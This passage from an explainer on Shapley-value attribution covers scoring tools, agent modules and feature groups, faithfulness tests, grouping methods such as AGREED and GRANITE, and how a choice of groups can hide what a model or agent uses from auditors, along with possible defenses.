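- Removing the highest-scoring tool lowered the similarity to the original response by 0.67 on average, compared with 0.05 for the lowest-scoring tool.
- After Horovicz added four irrelevant tools, the expected tool scored 0.53 on average and the irrelevant ones 0.07. The expected tool ranked first for six of seven prompts.

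The second result is weak evidence of faithfulness, because the scores already include the effect of removing each tool. The value function also measures similarity to the agent's original answer rather than correctness. If that answer is wrong because of a bad search result, the search tool still gets a high score. For the prompt "Calculate (5+6)*3", the calculator scored between 0.74 and 0.98. A language model can do this calculation without help, so the score shows that removing the calculator changed the response, not that the agent needed it.

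Removing a tool differs from removing its result. Without the tool, the agent may choose another tool or answer from memory, whereas deleting a result from a transcript leaves the agent's earlier decisions in place. AgentSHAP scores the set of tools for a single prompt and response, so it cannot show whether the order of the calls mattered.

### Scoring the agent's modules

Developers often turn a language model into an agent by adding instructions and software, called scaffolding. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) measured the contributions of five scaffolding modules. Because these modules are parts of the agent's design rather than its observations, their scores cannot show which message or tool result led to a particular action.

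The five modules have only 32 combinations, few enough to test them all and calculate exact Shapley values. The agent used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and answered 100 questions from each of two benchmarks, HotpotQA and GSM8K. HotpotQA requires combining facts from several articles and is scored from 0 to 1 by overlap with the correct answer. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems and is scored by the share of correct answers.

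| Module | HotpotQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 0.177 | 0.194 |
| Structured reasoning | 0.028 | 0.023 |
| Reflection after each step | 0.004 | 0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | 0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

Adding planning lowered the HotpotQA score for 15 of the 16 combinations of the other four modules. Over ten repetitions of the main comparison, an agent with only tool use averaged 0.233, while the agent with all five modules averaged 0.177.

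The tool-use module scored high partly because it also contained the instructions for submitting a final answer. Agents without it had no proper way to finish.

Averages can also hide changes of sign. Adding structured reasoning to tool use alone lowered the HotpotQA score by 0.068, but adding it to tool use, planning and reflection raised the score by 0.094. The results depended on the model, too. With Claude Haiku 4.5, tool use alone scored 0.396 and all five modules together scored 0.398, so the harm from extra modules practically disappeared. *SkillShapley* (2026) applies the same idea at a finer scale, treating the individual steps of an agent's written instructions as the players.

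The order of modules within the prompt also matters. In a preliminary test, the best order of the planning and tool instructions scored 62 percent higher than the worst. Shapley values average over the orders in which modules become available, but whenever two modules are both present, their text appears in the same order in the prompt. The Shapley values therefore apply only to the prompt order that was tested.

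## When group scores are faithful to the model

For the same policy and observation, the robot's Pedestrian group scores 6 if an engineer removes it alone, 0 if the engineer adds it alone, 2 as a grouped Shapley value and 3 as a sum of individual Shapley values. Such conflicts are common in practice. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84 percent of participants said they encountered disagreeing explanations in their daily work. Measuring which score is most faithful to the model doesn't settle the matter, because the measures of faithfulness also disagree.

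### Tests of faithfulness

Most tests remove or keep parts of the input and compare the change in output with what the scores imply. Shanklin and colleagues write eight such tests in a common notation, and the table adapts six of them to groups. $\phi_g$ is the score of group $g$, $D$ is a set of groups to remove, and $R_k$ contains the $k$ groups with the highest scores.

| Test | Formula or procedure | Better result |
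|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | $\mathbb{E}_D\bigl[\bigl(\sum_{g \in D}\phi_g - [v(N) - v(N \setminus D)]\bigr)^2\bigr]$ | Low |
| Faithfulness correlation | Correlation between $\sum_{g \in D}\phi_g$ and $v(N) - v(N \setminus D)$ over random sets $D$ of one size | High |
| Comprehensiveness | $v(N) - v(N \setminus R_k)$ | High |
| Sufficiency | $v(N) - v(R_k)$ | Low |
| Area over the perturbation curve | Average of $v(N) - v(N \setminus R_k)$ as $k$ grows from 0 | High |
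| Insertion | Average of $v(R_k)$ as $k$ grows | High |

The other two tests add random noise instead of removing anything. Noise in the top-ranked features should change the output a lot, and noise in the rest should change it little.

Of the eight tests, only infidelity depends on the absolute size of the scores. The robot's leave-one-out scores of 6, 6, 6 and 0 are three times its grouped Shapley values, so the two sets have the same ranking and the same correlation with any measured change, and the other seven tests cannot distinguish them.

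In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, three explanations of the same output each score best on a different test. The model has four features and outputs 20 when all are present. Removing one feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. When only two features are present, the output is 1 for features 1 and 2, 5 for features 1 and 4, 6 for features 3 and 4, and 7 for features 2 and 3.

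| Scores of features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency of top two (low is better) | Comprehensiveness of top two (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Infidelity covers only single removals in this example, so the first explanation, which lists exactly those effects, scores perfectly. But its top two features alone produce an output of only 1. Features 2 and 3 preserve more of the output than the other two pairs of top features, and removing features 3 and 4 lowers the output the most.

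Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement, because a list of scores can be interpreted in different ways. A high score might mean that the output depends on a feature, or that the feature is enough to support the output. Someone has to decide which interpretation matters for their purpose before testing it.

Even the scores that do best on a single test can change depending on which groups the test removes. The next table gives the average squared error of three sets of scores in predicting changes in the robot's output under the default partition.

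| Change to predict | Leave one group out (6, 6, 6, 0) | Add one alone (0, 0, 0, 0) | Grouped Shapley (2, 2, 2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing each group alone | 0 | 27 | 12 |
| Adding each group to an empty input | 27 | 0 | 3 |
| Removing all four groups together | 144 | 36 | 0 |

Each scoring rule does best on tests that make the same change to the input that the rule's definition uses. A benchmark that removes one group at a time therefore favors leave-one-out scores by construction.

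### The share of interactions between groups

Gabriel Laberge and Ola Ahmad trace both conflicts, the one between scores and the one between tests, to interactions that cross group borders. They prove this in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*. The pieces $\Delta(T)$, which explained the difference between grouped and summed scores, also explain this result. Say that $T$ crosses the border of $g$ if it contains features both inside and outside $g$. Each common rule then has the form

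$$\text{score}(g) = \sum_{\emptyset \neq T \subseteq g} \Delta(T) \;+ \sum_{T \text{ crosses the border of } g} w_g(T)\,\Delta(T).$$

The first sum is what the group contributes by itself, and every rule includes all of it. The rules differ only in the weights $w_g(T)$, which determine how much of each shared interaction the group gets. As before, $k(T)$ is the number of groups with a feature in $T$.

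| Rule | Weight $w_g(T)$ | Score of Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Add one group alone | 0 | 0 |
| Leave one group out | 1 | 6 |
| Grouped Shapley value | $1/k(T)$ | 2 |
| Summed Shapley value | $\lvert T \cap g\rvert / \lvert T\rvert$ | 3 |
| Banzhaf value, which weights all sets of other groups equally | $1/2^{k(T)-1}$ | 1.5 |
| Gain in a fixed order | 1 if $g$ is the last group of $T$ to arrive, otherwise 0 | 6 or 0 |

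*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two rules remove features in the same way, the difference between their scores is a weighted sum of interactions. The result covers single features and extends to groups.

If no interaction crosses a border, the second sum disappears and all the rules agree. For any set $S$ of groups, the output is then

$$v(S) = v(\emptyset) + \sum_{g \in S} \phi_g.$$

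Removing any set of groups lowers the output by exactly the sum of their scores, so infidelity is 0, and the faithfulness correlation is 1 whenever the scores vary enough for it to be defined. Removing the $k$ highest-scoring groups lowers the output more than removing any other $k$ groups, and keeping only those $k$ preserves the most output, so the same explanation scores best on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

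This agreement holds only if the tests remove whole groups and use the same baseline as the scores. It can also fail for tests that count a larger absolute change as better, as the noise tests do. If two groups score 1 and −5, removing the higher-scoring one changes the output by only 1. Ranking groups by the absolute value of their scores fixes that case, but not one with scores of 3, −3 and 2, where removing the top two together leaves the output unchanged.

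The theorem also does not determine whether to use marginal or conditional removal. Herbinger and colleagues prove that the two differ because of dependence among the features.

### AGREED: merging groups that interact

Laberge and Ahmad use the theorem to search for better groups. Their method is called AGREED, short for Adaptive Grouping to REduce Explanation Disagreements. According to a machine-written summary of the paper, it takes these steps:

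1. Start with every feature, or every small square patch of an image, as its own group.
2. Calculate each group's leave-one-out and add-one-alone scores, and square the difference between them.
3. Take the group with the largest squared difference, estimate how strongly it interacts with each possible partner, and merge it with the strongest one.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the total disagreement falls below a threshold or the number of groups reaches a chosen limit.

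One of the two scores in step 2 counts interactions between the group and the rest of the input in full, and the other leaves them out, so the difference between the scores is the sum of those interactions. Both scores take little compute. Interactions of opposite sign can cancel in this sum, so even if the scores agree on a single input, that does not prove that the groups are independent. For tables, AGREED averages over many inputs, which makes accidental cancellation less likely.

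Starting from the robot's six raw features, the difference is 6 for each of $p$, $s$, $o$ and $w$ and 0 for the clock and the brightness. Removing the pedestrian's position and speed together lowers the output by 6. Removing them separately also lowers it by 6 each time, so the effects do not add up and the two features interact. After merging them, the same comparison leads to merging the robot's own speed and then the wetness of the ground. The result is

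$$\{p,s,o,w\}: 6, \qquad \{c\}: 2, \qquad \{b\}: -2.$$

Every rule in the table of weights gives these three scores, and infidelity is 0 whichever groups an engineer removes. The scores are now unambiguous, but an engineer can learn little from them about what on the road mattered. Even if the engineer calls the first group "collision risk", its score of 6 does not show whether the policy used the pedestrian's speed or the state of the ground.

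On synthetic tables with a known additive structure, AGREED and two existing methods recovered the true groups. On a real marketing dataset, disagreement fell as AGREED merged groups, including disagreement with Shapley values, which the search does not compute. Infidelity and two other error measures moved toward zero.

A falling curve is weak evidence by itself, because merging everything into one group always produces perfect agreement. The image experiments are more informative because they compare partitions with the same average patch size. Laberge and Ahmad explained three image classifiers on MiniImageNet, a small subset of the ImageNet photographs. AGREED's patches had less disagreement and lower infidelity than a fixed grid or the patches from Quickshift, a method that segments images by color and position. The benefit of grouping depends on the model. On tabular data, it was larger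 for a model built mainly from pairwise interactions than for deep decision trees that can combine many features.

### Finding separable groups automatically

An earlier method also derives the groups from the model. Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, look for sets of features that do not interact with any feature outside the set, and give each set a single score. Their example is

$$f(x) = x_1 + 2x_2x_3,$$

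with three independent features that average 0 and an input of $(1,1,1)$. Each feature has a Shapley value of 1. But setting $x_2$ or $x_3$ to 0 lowers the output by 2, twice as much as setting $x_1$ to 0. Shapley Sets gives 1 to $x_1$ and 2 to the pair $\{x_2, x_3\}$.

To find the sets, the method starts with one feature $A$ and all the remaining features $B$. Measuring $v$ from the baseline, so that $v(\emptyset) = 0$, it checks whether

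$$\lvert v(A \cup B) - v(B) - v(A) \rvert > \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a threshold for ignoring small effects. If the difference is larger, the method splits $B$ in half and checks each half in the same way. When it reaches a single feature that interacts with $A$, it adds that feature to the group. For $n$ features, the number of checks grows in proportion to $n \log n$.

Splitting can lose an interaction that needs many features at once. In the robot example, the pedestrian's position interacts with the other five features together. Once the search splits $s$, $o$ and $w$ between halves, neither half contains all three, so neither check detects the interaction. The search would end with six separate features whose scores add up to 0 instead of 6. Sivill and Flach draw the comparison values at random from recorded inputs, which can prevent this. If the replacement values describe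 a fast robot on wet ground, the pedestrian's position and speed visibly interact, though a single unlucky draw could still miss the connection.

In tests on three synthetic functions, Shapley Sets had an error of zero, while ordinary Shapley values had average errors between 0.34 and 1.14. However, the tests define the correct score of each feature as the value of its whole group, so a method that divides this value among the members cannot be correct by that definition.

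Sivill and Flach also tested real data by removing the top-scoring item and measuring how close the prediction came to the baseline. On Boston house prices, the remaining distance was 0.020 for Shapley Sets with marginal removal, compared with 0.046 and 0.047 for two common approximations of Shapley values. Sivill and Flach acknowledge that the comparison may be less reliable because Shapley Sets may remove several features at once, while the other methods remove one.

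Their method can also group features that depend on each other in the data. If the model ignores a feature that is a copy of one it uses, grouping the two means that including the copy in the dataset doesn't change the group's score under conditional removal. But the groups found under conditional removal varied greatly with the threshold $\varepsilon$, because it is hard to decide how much correlation should count as a connection.

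A function such as $x_1x_2x_3$ produces a single group with a single score. Sivill and Flach concede that this is not useful as an explanation, although it shows that the model cannot be separated into parts.

### Dividing situations instead of merging features

Interactions can also disappear when an explanation covers a narrower range of inputs. In *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024) reduced interactions by explaining a model separately in different regions of its input space. Herbinger and colleagues generalize this approach in GRANITE. One of their examples contains the term $3x_1x_2$, where $x_2$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability and $x_1$ averages 0. Adding $x_1$ alone gives it a score of 0, because its effect averages out over the two values of $x_2$. Leaving out only $x_1$ gives it a score of $3x_1x_2$. Among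 inputs with $x_2 = 1$, both scores are $3x_1$.

GRANITE finds its regions with a decision tree. At each step, it tries splits on every feature and keeps the one that most reduces the disagreement between two chosen scores. It then undoes splits that reduce it too little. The two scores can differ in how they weight interactions or in their removal rule, so the method can also address the conflict between marginal and conditional removal.

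Herbinger and colleagues applied GRANITE to models that predict hourly bicycle rentals from ten features of the time and weather. In one analysis, GRANITE split the data mainly by whether the day was a working day. Rentals peaked at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. A single average effect for the hour had obscured this difference. The table shows how much disagreement remained on test data for a gradient-boosted decision tree model.

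| Source of disagreement | No split | Up to 2 regions | Up to 4 regions | Up to 8 regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for interactions | 100% | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| Marginal or conditional removal | 100% | 36% | 16% | 11% |

The approach works best when effects change abruptly, as they do between working days and weekends. If they change smoothly, matching the model closely may require too many regions for anyone to follow the explanation. Grouping features can help because GRANITE can then ignore interactions within a group and split only to remove those between groups.

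The robot shows what a regional score means. Consider only moments when the robot is moving on wet ground, and draw all replacement values from those moments. Replacing its own speed or the wetness of the ground then leaves the reason for braking intact, so

$$v(S) = 6\,[\,p, s \text{ both in } S\,] + 2\,[\,c \text{ in } S\,] - 2\,[\,b \text{ in } S\,].$$

The remaining interaction lies inside the Pedestrian group, which now gets 6 under every rule, while Vehicle and Ground get 0. These scores explain why the robot brakes at some moments and not others while moving on wet ground, which an engineer might well want to know. But a reader who overlooks the definition of the region could conclude that the ground has no effect on the policy.

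Analysts can also keep the original groups and report their interactions separately. AIhub's *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (2026) describes SPEX, a method that finds influential interactions in a language model's input, such as a double negative or several documents the model must combine. The article tests faithfulness by using the recovered attributions to predict the model's output for ablations that were not part of the search. In a sentiment task, SPEX was about as faithful as existing interaction methods on short inputs, and it stayed as faithful with thousands of features.

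For the robot, such a report could show that Pedestrian, Vehicle and Ground contribute 6 together and nothing alone. This is faithful to the model and keeps the familiar names. The report becomes harder to read with more interactions, since even four groups can form 15 combinations.

### Groups for the model and groups for a reader

In their slides, Laberge and Ahmad ask how to interpret the contribution of a group. Grouping the features that the model combines suits the model, but those groups may not match the ones that suit a reader, which put features together when they belong to one thing.

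The difference can have practical consequences in credit decisions. Lenders in the United States must state the principal reasons when they refuse credit. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo. It groups related inputs into factors that an applicant can understand and names the factors with the largest Shapley values. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving the two interacting factors 2 each, so a notice with two reasons omits both. Yet correcting either one would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting any other factor.

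Merging the two factors would give them a joint score of 4 under every rule and put them at the top of the list, so an applicant would know to check both entries. The lender would still have to explain that correcting one entry is enough, because the score does not show this.

Three criteria help in judging a partition:

- **Consistency:** different scoring rules give each group nearly the same score.
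- **Contiguity:** the members are next to each other in the image, text or sequence of events, so that a reader can point to the group.
- **Stability:** the groups stay the same after small changes to the data, the threshold or the model.

The criteria can conflict. For images, AGREED merges only neighboring patches, which keeps every group in one piece. If a policy brakes only when it detects both a pedestrian and a stop sign across the street, AGREED must either put the two in separate groups, even though they interact, or put them in one group with everything in between. AGREED also repeats its search for every image, so an agent that acts on a stream of images might get different groups from one moment to the next. A change in a group's score could then come from a change in its border. A partition fixed in advance avoids this, but it may be less consistent.

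A group's score can be ambiguous even if the model uses the group as a unit. The robot's Pedestrian group passes Zheng and colleagues' test for being used as a unit, but the same interaction also involves the robot's speed and the ground.

A partition can therefore lose information because interactions between groups make the scores ambiguous, or because a single score for a group omits what each member does. The sum of AGREED's squared differences over the groups measures the ambiguity.

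| Partition of the robot's inputs | Ambiguity between groups | Detail missing inside groups |
|---|---|---|
| Six single features | 144 | None |
| Default partition | 108 | Position or speed; clock or brightness |
| $\{p,s,o,w\}$, $\{c\}$, $\{b\}$ | 0 | The separate roles of $p$, $s$, $o$ and $w$ |
| Everything in one group | 0 | All of it |

Dividing a merged group's score among its members brings the ambiguity back, because different methods give the members different scores. Owen values give each member of $\{p,s,o,w\}$ a score of 1.5, while leaving out one member at a time gives each of them 6. The clock and the brightness do not interact with any other feature, so keeping them separate adds detail without adding ambiguity. The default partition loses detail by combining those two features and adds ambiguity by separating the pedestrian from the ground.

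## How a choice of groups can hide what the agent uses

Under the default partition, the robot's Camera score of 0 hides the clock's effect on braking. Such concealment can be unintentional, when people choose the groups in good faith but have no name for what the policy uses, or deliberate, when someone who knows what the policy uses chooses groups that hide it.

Deliberate and accidental hiding can produce the same scores, so nobody can infer intent from the scores alone. The remedy still depends on the intent, because a rule against changing the groups after seeing the scores restricts a dishonest vendor but doesn't help an honest engineer who never thought about the clock.

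### Categories that leave something out

Qian and colleagues sort every event in an agent's history into preset types, but an agent can also respond to things that are not events. Suppose an agent gives up on a task when the conversation gets too long. Every message adds to the length, so Shapley values would spread the credit over all the messages, and readers of the scores would not learn that length was the reason.

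An existing category can also mislead. Saliency maps correctly marked the opponent's paddle as important to the Pong agents, but readers had no category for an object used as a substitute for the ball.

*Less is More* (2025) compared two ways of dividing an image before scoring its regions. One used superpixels, which are small patches of similar color, and the other used Segment Anything, a model that outlines whole objects. The explanations scored noticeably differently on faithfulness tests, which the paper interprets as a sign of a gap between human and machine categories. But the regions may also have differed in number and size, which alone could change the results.

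Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) provide more direct evidence in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added artificial signals to training data so that the models demonstrably relied on them. They then tested whether three kinds of explanation, including feature attribution, would reveal this reliance to someone who did not know what to look for. The explanations were ineffective, especially for signals that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attribution could also indicate reliance on a signal that the model did not use. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, proposes a different way to measure detection and concludes that some explanations may be effective even when the signal is unknown.

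Neither paper is about groups, but the choice of groups can make this problem worse. If someone scores only the objects in an image, the results can't show that the agent uses a blurred background.

### Cancellation, relabeling and dilution

The robot example shows three ways in which a partition can hide an input. One is cancellation, where inputs in the same group push the output in opposite directions, as the clock and the brightness do in the Camera group. Faithfulness tests that remove whole groups do not detect this, because removing all of Camera leaves the output unchanged.

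Such effects may cancel most of the time but not always. Suppose the clock adds 2 to the log-odds of braking during the day and a bright image subtracts 2. On an ordinary afternoon with nobody around, the log-odds are 0, so the probability of braking is 50 percent. If the robot then enters a dark underpass, only the clock's effect remains, and the probability rises to 88 percent although nothing is in the way.

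Relabeling means putting an unwanted input in a group with a respectable name. An engineer might put the clock in the Pedestrian group because the tracking software attaches a time to every pedestrian it detects. Pedestrian then scores 4 instead of 2, and Camera, which now contains only the brightness, scores −2. The robot appears to respond strongly to pedestrians, but half of the Pedestrian score comes from the time of day.

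A car-insurance example from Jullum and colleagues shows how easily people can explain a group's score with a respectable reason. Their Personal Information group combines age, gender, marital status and single parenthood with income, education and distance to work. For one customer, a single mother of four who drives 27 miles to work, this group raises the predicted probability of a claim more than any other group does. Jullum and colleagues find this unsurprising, given her long drive and her two children who drive. But the group could get the same score if the model had reacted to her gender or single parenthood.

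In dilution, splitting other groups lowers a group's score. For example, Pedestrian's score falls from 3 to 2 when Vehicle and Ground are separate groups instead of one. If the clock has its own group, that group then ties with Pedestrian.

*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) analyzes the same arithmetic for people who sell training data. If two providers' datasets are valuable only together, each provider gets 1/2. If one provider then spreads its data over $k$ accounts, all of which are necessary, each account gets $1/(k+1)$, and so does the honest provider. The honest provider's share falls to 1/3 with two accounts and to 1/11 with ten, and the provider that split its data collects the rest. Burnat and Davidson prove that no payment rule can both give every account its exact Shapley value and prevent this gain.

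Using Banzhaf values instead would stop a provider from gaining by splitting into two accounts, but the honest provider's score would fall from 1/2 to 1/4.

Burnat and Davidson propose grouping data by evidence, such as near-identical content, instead of by declared owner. On synthetic classification tasks, this reduced what a provider could earn by submitting copies under false names from 1.74 to 0.96 times the honest payment. But similarity isn't enough to link two accounts whose data have nothing in common, which takes other evidence, such as connections between the accounts. An agent's inputs raise the same problem, because the readings for speed and wetness don't resemble each other.

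Merging other groups can completely hide an input that the agent uses. Suppose a robot has a camera, a radar and a laser scanner, and its policy adds 6 to the log-odds of braking if at least two of them report a pedestrian. When all three do, each sensor has a Shapley value of 2. If an engineer merges the radar and the laser scanner into a group called Ranging, that group alone is enough to add the 6, so it gets a Shapley value of 6 and the camera gets 0, although the policy treats all three sensors alike. Removing only the camera, or adding it when the other sensors are absent, also changes the log-odds by 0.

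The members of a group can therefore contribute even when the group's score is 0, as Lee and colleagues point out. The camera's summed score remains 2, since summed scores don't depend on how the other inputs are grouped. Summing prevents dilution but not cancellation or relabeling. In the original robot example, the clock and brightness together still score 0, and a Pedestrian group that includes the clock scores 5.

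### Grouping values instead of features

Cancellation, relabeling and dilution all result from grouping several features. One can also group the values of a single feature, for example by replacing exact ages with age brackets. This changes the input, while grouping features changes only which parts of it share a score.

Hyunseung Hwang and colleagues studied the effect of grouping values in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*. They used two datasets from a US census survey, both from Virginia in 2018:

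- ACS Income covers 46,144 people with 8 features each. The task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000.
- ACS Public Coverage covers 25,524 people with 16 features each. The task is to predict whether someone has public health insurance.

The classifiers were gradient-boosted decision trees. In some experiments, Hwang and colleagues trained a new classifier for each way of grouping the values. In others, they trained one classifier on the original values and changed only the data they gave to SHAP.

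Hwang and colleagues show this effect for one person in the ACS Income dataset, using a fixed classifier. With exact ages, age was the most important feature, with a score of 0.99. They then divided the age range into 12 brackets of equal width and replaced each age with the median age in its bracket. The score for age fell to 0.37, and age dropped to fifth place. The scores still implied the same yes-or-no prediction.

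They explain the mechanism with an invented lender whose data contain four people, aged 30, 40, 50 and 40. Ann, the 30-year-old, is unusually young in this group. SHAP scores her age by replacing it with ages drawn at random from the data, three out of four of which differ from hers. If the lender records only "under 50" or "50 and over", just one in four differs. Replacing her age then changes the input less often, so age tends to get less credit.

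Merging categories can have the same effect. With a fixed classifier on ACS Public Coverage, putting White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to 0. Hwang and colleagues suspect that being White is a strong signal by itself and that merging dilutes it. Their score for race is the sum of the scores of several yes-or-no columns, so it could also be lower because those scores partly cancel out.

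The largest changes came from retrained classifiers. In ACS Income, replacing exact ages with 5 or 10 brackets moved age up to 20 places in the feature ranking for some people. Since the dataset has only eight features, the ranking must count the yes-or-no columns of the categorical features separately. These results are weaker evidence of concealment, because a classifier trained on brackets may rely less on age, and a lower score would then be correct.

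An average can also hide effects on a few people. When Hwang and colleagues retrained a classifier to distinguish only between Asian people and everyone else, race became less important on average. But among the few people for whom race was still the most important feature, its average score was higher than before.

The experiments with a fixed classifier are most relevant to deliberate concealment. Hwang and colleagues imagine a vendor who prepares the data and an auditor who has only the prepared data and access to the model. The vendor wants to use a protected feature without making it look important, and can do so by grouping values, without retraining the model. Other researchers have produced misleading explanations by manipulating the model, the data or the records that the explanation method uses for comparison.

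An auditor would not reliably catch the vendor by checking whether the scores imply the original decision. The scores implied it for at least 88 percent of people when Hwang and colleagues grouped ages, and for at least 98 percent when they merged races. But with two age brackets in ACS Income, the scores implied the wrong decision for about one person in nine. An auditor with the original decisions could notice this, and one with the raw data could also explain the decisions using exact ages. Hwang and colleagues offer no technical defense, but recommend that audits also cover how people prepared the data.

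The same thing could happen with an agent if an engineer simplifies its observations before explaining them. Suppose the delivery robot brakes more readily in the last few minutes of its shift. If the engineer replaces each clock reading with the midpoint of the morning or afternoon, this effect disappears from the explanation, but the deployed robot still receives the exact time.

All this evidence comes from tabular classifiers. No published experiments appear to test whether a choice of groups can hide what an agent uses. The closest experiments vary the size of text segments. Wang and colleagues found that TracLLM remained effective when they divided the context into sentences or paragraphs instead of 100-word passages, which is some evidence that segment size matters little when a planted text causes the output.

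A finer division of the context is not always more informative. Tang and colleagues compared sentences with single words in ten conversations from each of two benchmarks. One version of Tokengeist averages the model's attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. On one benchmark, it found 13 percentage points more of the original sources when it scored sentences than when it scored words. Another version, which scores random subsets of the context, found 28 points more on the other benchmark when it scored words.

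### What the defenses catch and miss

The table lists precautions that engineers and auditors can take, and what each would reveal about the robot if someone started from the default partition. "Inference" marks a precaution that follows from how the scores work but that nobody appears to have tested against concealment.

| Defense | What it reveals about the robot | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the partition before seeing any scores | Nothing new | Inference |
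| Report several partitions | The clock's effect, if one partition separates it from the brightness | Advice from Jullum and colleagues |
| Show the largest member score in each group | Camera's total is 0, but its largest member score is 2 | Inference |
| Keep a group for unnamed inputs | Nothing, if both the clock and the brightness are in it | Inference |
| Test interactions across groups | Pedestrian, Vehicle and Ground work only together | Inference |
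| Check predictions by intervention | The clock's effect, if someone changes only the clock | Advice from Atrey and colleagues |

Fixing the partition in advance stops a vendor from trying many partitions and publishing the most flattering one. But a vendor who already knows the agent's policy can choose a misleading partition from the start, so someone with no stake in the result should choose it. Even that person has no neutral default partition to use. Agents keep encountering new objects and messages, so it is often impossible to list all the groups in advance. Whoever chooses the partition can instead fix a rule for forming groups, such as making every tool result a separate group.

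Sarpong and Commey recommend that any paper with Shapley scores name the value function used to compute them. By the same reasoning, the paper should also state the complete partition and any grouping of values.

Jullum and colleagues concede that grouping can disguise a single feature's contribution. They advise reporting several partitions, which reduces this risk. For the robot, one partition that separates the clock from the brightness is enough. However, six features have 203 possible partitions, and someone with something to hide can choose which ones to publish. An honest engineer may also draw several partitions that all hide the same feature's contribution.

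Attributions can also differ between partitions because of noise. According to *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), repeated runs with different background records can produce different explanations of the same prediction. An engineer should therefore use the same background records for every partition, then repeat the comparison with other samples.

Showing each group's largest member score exposes both cancellation and relabeling. If the clock is in the Pedestrian group, an entry such as "Pedestrian: 4, largest member: clock, 2" makes the relabeling obvious. Tang and colleagues already score each turn of a conversation by its strongest sentence, though for a different purpose.

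The largest member score can still misrepresent the group. When ten thermometers share a score of 10, the largest member score is only 1, so readers also need the total. Scoring the members also takes extra computation, so grouping reduces computation by less. If the members are single pixels, even the largest score may mean little to a reader.

Adding up the absolute values of the members' scores also prevents cancellation. Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, do this to measure how much six vision-language models rely on a video, a question and a list of possible answers. Applied to the robot's individual Shapley values, their measure moves Camera from last place to first, with 40 percent of the total, followed by Pedestrian with 30 percent and Vehicle and Ground with 15 percent each.

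This measure does not show the direction of an effect. A group with many features can also get a large share from many small scores, so Pollard and Wray calculate an average per feature as well. The two measures can give opposite impressions, as they did for VideoLLaMA3, a model that received up to 180 video frames. The video as a whole contributed strongly, but the average frame contributed little compared with the average word. Relabeling can still hide an unwanted input, because the absolute value of its score counts toward whatever group it is in.

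A group for unnamed inputs could contain background pixels, timestamps, formatting and anything else that has no obvious place. If it scores high, the engineer knows that the named categories are missing something, but not what. Contributions can cancel in this group too. If the clock and the brightness are the robot's only unnamed inputs, the group scores 0. The group also can't contain anything that isn't a raw feature, such as the length of a conversation or the distance between two objects.

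Tests for interactions across groups help mainly with dilution. Methods such as AGREED, from Laberge and Ahmad, can show that Pedestrian's score of 2 is part of a joint effect of 6. They don't reveal that the agent uses the clock, because the clock's effect doesn't depend on any other input. Camera passes the test perfectly, and so does the clock when placed in the Pedestrian group.

The most direct check is to change an input and see whether the behavior changes. If the explanation implies that the time of day doesn't matter, an engineer can change only the clock and measure whether the robot brakes less often. This test doesn't require dividing the inputs into groups, but even an honest engineer may not think to change the clock if they have no category for it. A systematic search over the raw features wouldn't depend on someone thinking of it.

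*STACHE* (2025) describes a search of this kind for agents in environments with discrete states. It treats the policy as a black box and looks for the smallest changes to a state that change the agent's action. It also maps the region of nearby states in which the action stays the same. For competent agents, these regions tended to be small for actions that require precision, such as picking something up, and larger for general navigation.

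Engineers who check only whether the action changes can still miss that the robot uses the clock. When a pedestrian is in the robot's way, setting the clock to its neutral value lowers the log-odds of braking from 6 to 4, but the robot still brakes about 98 percent of the time. On the ordinary afternoon with nobody around, the same change lowers the probability of braking from 50 to 12 percent. Engineers therefore learn more from interventions if they include borderline situations and measure probabilities as well as the chosen action.
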